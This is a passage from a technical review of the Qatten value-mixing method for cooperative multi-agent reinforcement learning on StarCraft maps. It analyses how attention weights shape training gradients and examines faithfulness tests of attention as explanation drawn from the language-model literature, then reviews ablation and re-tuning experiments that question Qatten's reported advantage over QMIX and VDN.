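The weights do affect how the mixer ranks worse joint actions. Suppose agent 1 or agent 2 makes a mistake that lowers its own value by 0.5. With the first set of weights, the team's value falls by 0.31 if agent 1 makes the mistake and by 0.38 if agent 2 does. With the second set, it falls by 0.67 for agent 1's mistake and 0.42 for agent 2's. Neither ranking affects agents that take their best actions.

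### Weights scale the training signal

The weights influence behaviour through training. Let e = y − Q_tot be the error at one stored time step. Training reduces e², whose derivative with respect to agent i's value is

∂(e²)/∂Q_i = −2 e k_i

Every agent receives the same error multiplied by its own total weight. In the three-agent example, agent 2's error signal is about 22% larger than each of the others' (0.76/0.62 ≈ 1.22). Scaling the error is the best-supported meaning of a weight in Qatten, because it follows from the loss and requires no interpretation of heads or features. *Revisiting QMIX* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also approaches credit through gradients, to make QMIX distinguish more sharply between agents.

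The correction to an agent's value does not depend on whether that agent caused the error. If agent 3's value was already accurate and agent 1's was too low, training still raises both by the same amount, because they have the same weight. If the team did worse than predicted, e is negative and training lowers the value of the agent with the largest weight the most. On 5m_vs_6m, the high weight on the last surviving Marine therefore means its values receive the strongest corrections late in the battle, upward or downward, rather than a bonus for surviving.

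Several other parts of training come between a weight and what an agent learns:

- The target y includes the team value at the next time step. A rise of 1 in agent 2's value there raises the target by γ times agent 2's total weight at that step, and this affects the corrections of all the agents.
- If the agents share one network, a correction to one agent's value also changes the values of the others.
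- Some optimisers divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. This removes much of the effect of a factor common to all the weights, so the ratios between agents matter more than the absolute sizes.

Training also changes the weights themselves. Write Q^h = Σ_j λ_j,h Q_j for the output of head h, leaving out any head weight. If agent i's score in that head rises slightly, the output changes at the rate

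∂Q^h/∂z_i,h = λ_i,h (Q_i − Q^h)

Head 1 in the example outputs 2.21. The rates are 0.38 for agent 1, −0.12 for agent 2 and −0.26 for agent 3. If the target is above Q_tot, the error pushes agent 1's score up and the other two scores down, even though agent 2 has the most attention. If the target is below Q_tot, the directions reverse. An agent's weight can therefore rise because its value is above the head's average when Q_tot is below the target. This may happen more often for units with a high cooldown, which could lead a head to favour them, but the formula does not measure what those units did for the team.

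### Agent values in the keys on MMM2

All of this assumes the weights do not depend on the agent values. Yang and colleagues made an exception on the MMM2 map, where they used the version with head weights and added each agent's value to the features in its key. They say this could make the relation between Q_tot and the agent values more non-linear. Qatten won a median of 79% of test battles on that map, compared with 61% for QMIX.

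With this change, the score of agent i gains a term g_h Q_i, where g_h is the head's coefficient on the agent value in the current state. Raising Q_i then has two effects on the head's output. The value counts for more directly, at the rate λ_i,h. The score also rises by g_h for each unit of value, which moves attention towards or away from agent i. Adding the two effects over all heads gives

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i = Σ_h w_h λ_i,h [1 + g_h (Q_i − Q^h)]

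The slope is no longer the total weight, and it can be negative. In a single head, it is negative when g_h (Q_i − Q^h) is below −1. For example, if a head scores agents only by their values, with g_h = 1, and those values are 4, 2 and 1, the attention weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the head outputs 3.65. The slopes are 1.14, −0.07 and −0.07. If agent 3 switches to an action worth 2 instead of 1, the output falls from 3.65 to 3.57 because the switch reduces agent 1's weight.

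This breaks Individual-Global-Max. Agent 3 would choose the action worth 2, but the head computes a higher team value if agent 3 takes the one worth 1. Training would also move such an agent's value in the wrong direction, lowering it when the target is above Q_tot. The algorithm finds the best next joint action by choosing each agent's best action separately, so it could miss the true maximum when it computes the target.

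Other heads can outweigh a negative slope, but the design doesn't guarantee it. Yang and colleagues write that Qatten naturally satisfies ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0, which is correct when the keys contain only unit features. They do not revisit the claim for MMM2 or report any slopes. The 79% shows that the method can work well on MMM2, perhaps because g_h stayed small or the agents' values stayed close together.

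QPLEX's weights also depend on the actions, but it avoids this problem because the weights are positive and multiply advantages, which are never above zero. So no joint action can have a higher team value than the one in which every agent takes its best action, whatever the weights are.

The Shapley formula fails on MMM2 along with the others, because one agent's value now changes its teammates' weights. A reader with the trained mixer can check how serious the problem is in a given state. If the size of g_h times the gap between the largest and smallest agent value is below 1 in every head, all the slopes are positive. Otherwise, automatic differentiation gives the slopes, and a negative slope means that Q_tot falls when that agent's value rises.

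## Tests of attention as explanation in language and multi-agent models

Qatten's formula lets us settle by algebra some questions that language-model researchers had to settle by experiment. From 2019 they argued over whether the attention weight on a word shows how much that word mattered to a model's output. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes, and plausible if it looks convincing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, points out that attention patterns can be plausible without being faithful, and that observing weights alone cannot establish a cause. The readings of StarCraft heat maps are plausible. Researchers developed the tests of faithfulness on models that process text, and some of these tests give very different results in a mixer, where a weight multiplies a single number.

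### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models to classify texts and answer questions. A recurrent network processed each text in both directions and turned every word into a vector that also carried information about the surrounding words. Attention then averaged these vectors.

They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes with the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in output after deleting the word. For each text they computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that, like gamma, compares agreeing and disagreeing pairs. They repeated the gradient comparison with a simpler network that processed each word separately. The ranges in the table cover the two classes of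 each classification task.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent network | Gradient, simple network | Leave-one-out, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

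The noise that irrelevant words add to a rank correlation is unlikely to explain the low figures by itself, because the gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was the cause. The attention weight on "waste" applies to the vector the network produces at that word, which any word in the review may have influenced.

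Attention weights match gradients more closely in Qatten than in their simple network. With the attention weights fixed, the gradient of Q_tot with respect to agent i's value equals the total weight k_i. Ranking agents by gradient or by total weight therefore gives the same order in every state, even in an untrained mixer, so a perfect score on this test would not show that training produced a meaningful head. The MMM2 version includes agent values in its keys, so its rankings match only if the weights are held fixed when the gradient is calculated. A single head's ranking can still differ from the gradient ranking, as head 1's did in the three-agent example once head weights were added.

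Unit features need a different gradient. Cooldown in the key input can reach the team value only by changing the attention weights, so holding them fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, would give a gradient of zero for every feature. If the gradient passes through the softmax and the query stays fixed, the result for feature f of unit i is

∂Q_tot/∂u_i,f = Σ_h w_h λ_i,h β_h,f (Q_i − Q^h)

where β_h,f is head h's coefficient on that feature, Q^h is the head's weighted average of the agent values, and w_h is 1 in the version without head weights. A head can have a large cooldown coefficient and give unit i a large weight, and yet unit i's cooldown will have almost no effect through that head if Q_i is close to Q^h.

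### Shuffled and substituted weights

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times. For one negative film review, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had held most of the attention. It was larger for hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words decide those cases.

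They then searched for substitute weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. The substitutes often came close to the maximum divergence. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

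Such substitutes are easy to find in a mixer. Head 1 in the three-agent example gives weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 to agent values of 4, 2 and 1, and outputs 2.21. Weights of 0.40, 0.01 and 0.59 also give 2.21, although agent 2 goes from the most attention to almost none. With five agents, four of a head's weights can vary independently, and three still can if its output is held fixed.

Shuffling the weights is no more informative at a single time step. Moving the largest total weight from agent 2 to agent 1 raises Q_tot from 5.12 to 5.40, but no shuffle changes Q_tot when the agent values are equal. A small change may therefore mean only that the agent values are similar. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) found something comparable in text models, where rankings by attention became more useful after training had made the vectors for different words less alike.

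Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the substitution experiment separated the attention component from the network it had been trained with. Jain and Wallace had solved for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They had acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce these substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

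The objection is strong in Qatten's case. Agents 1 and 3 in the example differ only in type, so a head that gave them 0.40 and 0.59 would need a type coefficient of about −0.4. The same key matrix and query network would also have to produce suitable weights in all the other states. But the objection does not justify reading a single head's weights as feature assignments, because different heads can have nearly the same total weights.

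### Wiegreffe and Pinter's alternative tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the model with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They reasoned that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets.

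*SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) ran the same control on networks that classify brain recordings. Fixing the weights at equal values in training and testing changed mean performance by at most 0.36 points in six comparisons, and the learned weights were already nearly equal. Qatten's weights on 5m_vs_6m are also similar, so learning them may contribute little to performance there too. Only retraining Qatten with equal weights could settle this.

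For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models from different seeds to see how much attention varies without an adversary. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, the weights stayed much the same. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's substitute weights looked less remarkable. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable attention on the diabetes data.

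Stable attention can still be unfaithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared attention with the measured effect of interventions in networks that detect fake speech. The correlation was 0.62 in one setting (p = 0.03) and −0.28 in another (p = 0.35), although the attention maps were stable in both. In the second setting, one branch of the network consistently received attention, yet removing that branch lowered the error. Likewise, if a cooldown head appeared in every Qatten seed, this would show that training reliably produces such a head, but not that the head affects the team value.

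The third test gave the saved attention weights to a simpler model that looked at each word without its neighbours. If the weights carry real information about which words matter, they should help this model too. The fourth test trained a complete second model, called an adversary, to copy the first model's predictions on the whole dataset while moving its attention weights away from the first model's. The next table gives F1 scores for both tests, with the last three columns showing the simpler model guided by different weights.

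| Dataset | Full model, learned weights | Full model, equal weights | Guided by equal weights | Guided by learned weights | Guided by adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The learned weights were better guides than equal weights on every dataset, and better than weights that the simpler model learned for itself. On all four datasets, an adversary whose weights had an average divergence above 0.4 from the original's classified about as well as the original. But the adversaries' weights were poor guides except on the anaemia data, where they had stayed closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the learned weights captured something meaningful, but that the adversaries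 should concern anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation.

The trained adversary is the most useful of the four tests for a mixer, with some changes. Qatten's team value is linear in the agent values, so a second mixer that reproduces c(s) and every total weight k_i gives the same Q_tot for any agent values. The adversary should be trained to match those quantities on the saved states while making its heads differ from the original ones. The comparison has to pair the most similar heads first, since otherwise the adversary could succeed by swapping heads 1 and 4. If it matches the total weights closely on new battles without any head that follows cooldown, then the original team values did not require a cooldown head.

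### Removing highly weighted inputs

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an input's attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked how the output changed. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one. But in the recurrent models with attention over sentences, in 84% to 90% of cases neither change altered the predicted class.

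They next removed inputs in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often did better. In each of the 16 models whose encoder mixed neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Models without such an encoder needed far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

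That last result might seem to favour Qatten, which does not mix the agent values before weighting them. The arithmetic is less encouraging. Removing agent i from head h and rescaling the other weights changes the head's output by

−λ_i,h (Q_i − Q^h) / (1 − λ_i,h)

For head 1 in the three-agent example, which outputs 2.21 with everyone present, this gives:

| Agent removed | Attention weight | Agent value | Output without it | Change |
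|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 4 | 1.73 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2 | 2.50 | +0.29 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1 | 2.54 | +0.33 |

Removing the agent with the most attention has the smallest effect, because its value is close to the average. Serrano and Smith's gradient ranking wouldn't help either. The derivative of the head's output with respect to the weight λ_i,h is Q_i, so the ranking would list the agents by value. All these results depend on where zero is set for each agent's values, which is arbitrary.

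A removal test on a mixer needs a numerical outcome, because a mixer has no predicted class that could change. *CVTA* (2026) uses one for time-series forecasts. It removes the three variables with the most attention, or the three with the least, and measures the change in squared error on the same predictions, with a 95% margin of error. Removing the most attended variables made the forecasts substantially worse, which is evidence that attention is faithful in that network. For Qatten, the corresponding outcome would be the squared difference between Q_tot and its training target.

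An untrained network is a necessary comparison here too. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) explains networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the single most important location changed the next decision in 47% of steps for one trained network, and in 27% of steps when that network had random weights. The drop in the log-probability of the original decision separated the two far better, at 6.18 with trained weights and 0.01 with random weights. Three ways of calculating importance were almost equally faithful in these tests but disagreed about which kind of input mattered.

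Removal can also put a network in a situation it was not trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to exclude such cases. An explanation must predict the effects of interventions, and the network must have been trained on states like those the interventions create. A Qatten mixer that does not mask dead units is never trained with an agent left out of the softmax. Setting a unit's features to zero, both in its key and in the full state, is closer to the training data because SMAC represents dead units this way. To match a dead unit fully, the agent's value should also be set to that of doing nothing.

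### The sign of an effect

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether an input supports an output or counts against it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the input with the largest weight counts against the model's answer. They removed that input from each example and counted a violation if the model became more confident in its original answer. They averaged over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

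| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Older measures of faithfulness gave similar scores to examples with and without a violation, so they did not detect the problem. Violations became more common as the researchers added layers to their networks.

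In Qatten, raising an agent's value always raises Q_tot as long as agent values are not in the keys, so the total weights have the right sign for that change. They can have the wrong sign for removing an agent; in the table for head 1, agent 2 has the most attention, but removing it raises the output, which Liu and colleagues would count as a violation. Multiplying attention by the gradient with respect to the weight does not fix this, since it gives λ_i,h Q_i, which is positive for all three agents. Whether removal raises or lowers the output depends on the sign of Q_i − Q^h.

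The same sign determines whether raising cooldown raises or lowers the team value. Raising the cooldown of either agent 1 or agent 2 in the key input gives that agent more of head 1's attention, but the head's output rises for agent 1 and falls for agent 2. Someone told only that head 1 gives more attention to units that have just fired could not predict whether Q_tot would rise or fall. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, treats an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. By that standard, "head 1 tracks cooldown" may be a faithful account of the head's weights but a poor one of the team value.

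### Attention between agents

Few researchers have run such tests on teams of agents. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) describe interpretability work in this field as anecdotal. They suggest analysing mixing networks to find groups of agents with similar roles. They also call for reliable evaluation methods, because there are no known correct explanations to compare with.

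The closest study to a test of Qatten is by Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*. Its attention is in the policy, the network that chooses the agents' actions, and not in a mixer. Each agent sends a message to every agent, including itself, and an attention layer weights the incoming messages before the agent acts. Kailas and colleagues trained teams of three, four and five agents on three simulated tasks:

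- In blind navigation, each agent travels to its own goal without sensors to detect the others, so it must rely on messages to avoid collisions.
- In blind passage, the team moves through a narrow gap in a wall and returns to formation on the other side.
- In blind discovery, the agents search for a landmark, and at least two must reach it together.

They compared three ways of identifying the influential messages. Attention Explainer uses the attention weights themselves. GNNExplainer searches for a strength between 0 and 1 to give each communication link, so that the weakened network keeps as much information as possible about the original output. GraphMask either keeps or cuts each link.

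A good explanation should be both necessary and sufficient. Positive fidelity measures necessity by how much the policy's output changes when only the complement of the explanation remains, with each link set to 1 minus its strength in the explanation. Negative fidelity measures sufficiency by how much the output changes when only the explanation remains, so lower is better. Delta fidelity is positive fidelity minus negative fidelity. Unfaithfulness is 1 − exp(−D), where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution over actions moves when only the explanation remains. Unfaithfulness is 0 if the distribution doesn't change and approaches 1 for large changes.

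Over 50 rollouts (complete runs of a task) per condition, GNNExplainer tended to have the best delta fidelity, followed by attention and then GraphMask. On unfaithfulness, attention was slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four. The choice of measure affected which method looked better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this as a general problem, since accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

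Kailas and colleagues then retrained the policies with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, which pushes each agent to concentrate on a few messages. Attention now beat GNNExplainer on both delta fidelity and unfaithfulness. The penalty generally reduced task performance only slightly, with some exceptions. In blind passage with four agents, for example, the average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1 and the share of runs without collisions between agents fell from 58% to 32%, although the success rate rose from 69% to 100%. When they tested navigation policies on larger teams than those in training, attention no longer consistently beat GNNExplainer.

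The theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker than the results. It relies on lower entropy increasing the distance between the explanation and its complement, which does not always happen. For one agent, this distance is Σ_j |2α_j − 1|, where α_j is the weight on message j. With five messages, equal weights give a distance of 3. Weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 have much lower entropy but give the same distance. Weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have higher entropy than the second set but give a larger distance, 3.4.

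Part of the measured gain may also come from the masks. When five messages have equal weights of 0.2, the complement still contains every link at a strength of 0.8, so removing the explanation changes little. When the weights are sharper, the complement removes the attended links almost completely, which alone can raise positive fidelity. The penalty also creates a different policy, so its better scores do not make the original policy's attention map any more faithful.

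The results do not carry over directly to Qatten. In these policies, a weight multiplies a list of 32 or 64 numbers that further layers process, and changing the weight can change what an agent does. In a mixer, an entropy penalty would also affect the agents' error signals, because each agent's total weight scales its signal. If all four heads gave one agent a weight of 0.96 and each of the other four agents 0.01, the first agent's error signal would be 96 times as strong as each of the others'.

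*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests an explanation by deleting the 3 or 10 actions that the explanation ranks as most responsible for a dangerous event, generating a new simulation, and measuring how much the final risk falls. Rankings based on Shapley values did better than random scores and the other methods tested. This kind of test can show whether an action affected the outcome, whereas changing a mixer's weights after a battle cannot.

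### A faithfulness score as a training goal

Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*, made agreement with gradients part of the reward. Their three agents divide the power, bandwidth and computing capacity of a mobile network among three kinds of service, using six attention modules. The explainability score of an attention vector A in state s is 0.3 times a score for low entropy, plus 0.3 times a score for similar attention in similar states, plus 0.4 times

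Corr(A(s), |∂U/∂s|)

where U is the total utility of the services. Fatehi and colleagues call this correlation faithfulness and describe the resulting explanations as faithful.

Training on the score makes it much weaker evidence, because the attention can learn to match the gradients whether or not it drives the decisions. The absolute value also discards the sign of the effect, which Liu and colleagues found that attention gets wrong. U measures service performance, so its gradient reflects the mobile network's response as well as what the policy uses. In the paper's example, attention identified an overfull buffer and interference from another service as causes of a delay, and the agents restored the service in 18 milliseconds. This shows fast control, but the paper reports no test that changes the attention weights and checks whether the decision changes too.

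The same score would be useless for Qatten's total weights if it used the gradient with respect to agent values, because the correlation would be 1 in every state where the weights differ.

### Explaining why a head attends

The earlier tests examine how attention weights affect the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) instead explains where the weights come from. It splits each attention score in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku into a sum of terms. Some terms each pair one feature at the query position with one at the key position, and others cover fixed offsets and whatever the features don't capture. The features are patterns that a separate network had learned to detect inside the model, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

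In one example, the model completes a text about Aunt Sally by repeating "Sally" after a second "Aunt". The terms suggested that the responsible heads attend to names, and especially to the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers checked this by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from only the key side of those heads. The model then predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, probably because heads in later layers compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

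Most of this is easier in Qatten. The key features already have names, and the heads work in parallel in a single layer, so no later head can compensate. The feature coefficients β_h(s) already give the key side of the decomposition. The query side can explain why a coefficient changes from one state to the next. The query comes from 64 hidden units with activations a_m(s), so head h's coefficient on feature f is

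β_h,f(s) = b_h,f + Σ_m a_m(s) M_m,f

where b_h,f is a fixed offset and the numbers M_m,f follow from the learned weights. On 5m_vs_6m, this gives 65 terms for each of the four features. If head 1's cooldown coefficient turns negative late in a battle, the terms show which hidden units caused the change. The hidden units have no names, though, and finding out what they respond to would take further work.

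Kamath and colleagues note that their method explains scores but does not directly explain the competition between scores in the softmax. In Qatten, using the log ratio of two agents' weights avoids this problem. The key-side intervention also has a direct equivalent in Qatten, which is to change a unit's cooldown only in the key input to head 1 and record both the weights and Q_tot.

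## What happens when the attention is changed or removed

The agents play without the mixer, so attention can affect a team's win rate only through training. Testing whether it does requires training new teams with the attention altered or removed. The closest experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and most changed several parts of the mixer at once.

### Noise or zeros in place of the state

In 2024, Marchesini and colleagues trained teams whose mixers received either random numbers between 0 and 1 or a list of zeros instead of the game state. They expected this to do little harm, because the state cannot change which joint action the agents pick. The teams trained on SMAClite, with ten runs per method. The table shows average returns, where 20 means the team destroyed the whole enemy army. Each side has five Stalkers and ten Zealots on 5s10z, and seven of each on 7sz.

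| Mixer | Input | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5s10z | 7sz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatten | state | 12.2 ± 0.4 | 16.5 ± 1.7 | 10.7 ± 0.8 |
| Qatten | noise | 11.8 ± 1.1 | 12.0 ± 0.6 | 11.3 ± 0.5 |
| Qatten | zeros | 11.7 ± 1.1 | 11.9 ± 0.3 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| QMIX | state | 16.0 ± 2.7 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 16.7 ± 1.9 |
| QMIX | noise | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 9.2 ± 0.8 | 12.7 ± 0.3 |
| QMIX | zeros | 11.4 ± 0.9 | 8.0 ± 0.2 | 12.0 ± 0.6 |
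| QPLEX | state | 17.4 ± 2.7 | 16.4 ± 2.4 | 16.3 ± 3.2 |
| QPLEX | noise | 13.9 ± 1.2 | 16.4 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 0.8 |
| QPLEX | zeros | 14.4 ± 1.2 | 17.1 ± 0.3 | 12.5 ± 1.0 |

Without the state, Qatten did about as well as before on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 7sz but lost about 4.5 points on 5s10z. QMIX got worse on all three maps.

Part of QMIX's loss came from training settings that did not suit the new inputs. When Marchesini and colleagues tuned the settings for noise and zeros on 5s10z, QMIX rose to 14.5 with noise and 14.7 with zeros, close to its 15.8 with the state. Tuned QPLEX reached 18.0 and 18.3, compared with 16.2 with the state. If the ± figures are standard errors, like the shading in the paper's plots, QPLEX's gain of 2.1 with zeros has a standard error of about 2.2 and could easily be due to chance. Extra tuning did not help Qatten significantly.

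What the Qatten rows show about attention depends on whether the noise and zeros also replaced the unit features in the keys. The paper does not say. The unit features are part of the state, so a program that cuts them out of the state vector would pass on the zeros, but a program could also store them separately. The two possibilities have very different meanings:

- **Keys replaced.** With zeros, every unit has the same key, so every unmasked attention weight is 1/n for n agents. The head weights and the state term c(s) become constants. The mixer is then VDN with a fixed scale and offset, and the similar returns on two maps would mean that the learned weights brought no benefit there.
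- **Keys kept.** With zeros, each head's query is the same in every state, and so are its feature coefficients. A head could still favour units with a high cooldown throughout the battle. The similar returns would mean only that the coefficients did not need to change with the state.

In both cases the mixer also lacked c(s), so the drop on 5s10z may have nothing to do with attention. QMIX, which has no attention, lost even more on that map before tuning.

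Qatten's poor performance makes its rows harder to interpret. With the state, it scored 12.2 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 10.7 on 7sz, roughly what QMIX scored there without the state. A mixer that has not learned to use the state should lose little when the state is removed. On 5s10z, the one map where Qatten kept up with QMIX and QPLEX, it did lose several points. Three maps are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with the state mattering to Qatten when training goes well, and they do not support the conclusion that its attention is useless.

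Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the restricted form of Qatten's team value may explain its low returns. But other researchers have got much better results from Qatten on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, including a median win rate of 62% in the re-test described below. Wins at that rate would give an average return of 12.4, before counting any damage dealt in lost battles. The Qatten teams in the noise experiment therefore probably performed well below what the method can achieve.

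### QPLEX without its attention

In 2020, Wang and colleagues replaced the attention heads that compute QPLEX's weights on advantages with a single ordinary network layer. Averaged over their StarCraft maps, the changed version won about as often as the original. Increasing the number of heads from four to ten also made no difference, and adding a second layer to the attention module may have slowed learning slightly.

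This experiment changed how QPLEX computes its weights, but the single layer can still give each agent a different weight in each state. The result shows that a QPLEX team can win without separate heads, so a pattern in one head is not necessary for winning. It does not show whether the unequal weights are useful, and a trained QPLEX network with heads may still rely on its heads.

QPLEX learned one small payoff game faster with a larger attention module of three layers and ten heads. The game is a harder version of the table on which Qatten ranked the best joint action last. Two other joint actions have a payoff of 6, close to the best payoff of 8, and the payoff is still −12 when only one agent chooses its part of the best joint action. Wang and colleagues explain that this game requires very precise values to tell the best joint action from the next best, whereas one layer and four heads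 are enough for StarCraft.

They also tested a version with neither the attention nor the rescaling of agent values by r_i and b_i. It performed worse, so they concluded that the rescaling is useful. This is more relevant to Qatten than the attention result, because r_i is the closest counterpart to Qatten's total weight k_i. It suggests that state-dependent multipliers can help. However, removing the rescaling also removes the offsets b_i, which play much the same role as c(s), so the multipliers may not explain the difference in performance.

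### Win rates after equal tuning

Training settings can affect win rates more than the mixer does, so a higher win rate for Qatten than for QMIX is indirect evidence for attention only if the two methods differ in nothing else. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, searched the same range of settings for each method and then trained on 10 million samples. For Qatten, this meant changing the optimiser from RMSProp to Adam, raising the batch from 32 battles to 128, and using targets computed over several steps.

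The next table compares the median win rates from Yang and colleagues' original runs with those from the re-test.

| Map | Qatten, original | QMIX, original | Qatten, re-test | QMIX, re-test | VDN, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 74% | 63% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 16% | 1% | 62% | 75% | 43% |
| MMM2 | 79% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

In Hu and colleagues' tests, Qatten's lead over QMIX disappeared on two maps and reversed on the third. They used a newer version of StarCraft II and trained for longer, so their absolute win rates cannot be compared with the original ones, but comparisons between methods within each study are still informative.

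The same is probably true of bane_vs_bane, where Yang and colleagues credited Qatten's lead over QMIX, 97% to 62%, to attention on the Banelings. Hu and colleagues found that QMIX reached a 100% win rate on this map even before they tuned it for each map, so its original 62% may reflect its settings or the shorter training. They did not report a result for Qatten on this map.

Changing a single setting can shift win rates by as much as the gaps that Yang and colleagues reported. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, widening QMIX's networks from 64 units to 256 raised its win rate by 18 percentage points, and extending the period of random exploration from 100,000 steps to 500,000 raised it by 23. Qatten's original lead on that map was 15 points. On the corridor map, switching from RMSProp to Adam raised QMIX's win rate from almost zero to almost 100%. The ranking was already unstable before the re-test. Hu and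 colleagues point out that Qatten did worse than ordinary QMIX in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

VDN is the more useful comparison for attention because it gives every agent the same weight. Across the nine StarCraft maps in the re-test, the average win rates are 94.3% for QMIX, 92.7% for Qatten, 91.9% for QPLEX and 90.4% for VDN. Almost all of Qatten's advantage over VDN comes from one map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Without that map, the averages are 96.5% for Qatten and 96.4% for VDN.

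Many of the other maps were too easy to show a difference, since both methods won all or nearly all their battles. Hu and colleagues also suggest that equal weights might do well in SMAC because most of the reward comes from damage and kills, which can be split into a simple sum of the agents' contributions.

Qatten's 19-point lead over VDN on 3s5z_vs_3s6z is the strongest evidence in these results that its additional components help. This is also the map where Yang and colleagues saw an attention head favour units that had just fired. But Qatten differs from VDN in its attention weights, its head weights and c(s), and any of these could account for the lead. QMIX, which has no attention, did even better on that map.

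No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat these experiments with Qatten. Recent work on other mixers shows that it is hard to tell why a new mixer performs better. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced QMIX's hypernetwork with a mixer that uses the pattern of messages between agents. Its teams took 19.7 steps in a predator–prey task, compared with 21.4 for QMIX. The paper attributes this to better credit assignment, but the new mixer, unlike QMIX, also treats agents the same regardless of their order in the input. *SPECTra* (2025) credits this property for better results on SMACv2. Qatten applies the same key matrix to every unit, so it could also learn faster because it shares parameters, without any head specialising in a feature. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) found that QPLEX's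 mixer gave no improvement over a shared network in simple single-agent tasks, where the mixer combines the parts of one action.

### Retraining with equal weights

The simplest way to isolate attention is to set every attention weight to 1/n and train again. The team value becomes

Q_tot = c(s) + (W(s) / n) Σ_i Q_i

where W(s) is the sum of the head weights, or 4 in the version without them. Unlike VDN, this mixer keeps c(s) and an overall scale that can change with the state. It differs from Qatten only in the attention weights. If the original mixer masks dead units, n should be the number of living units.

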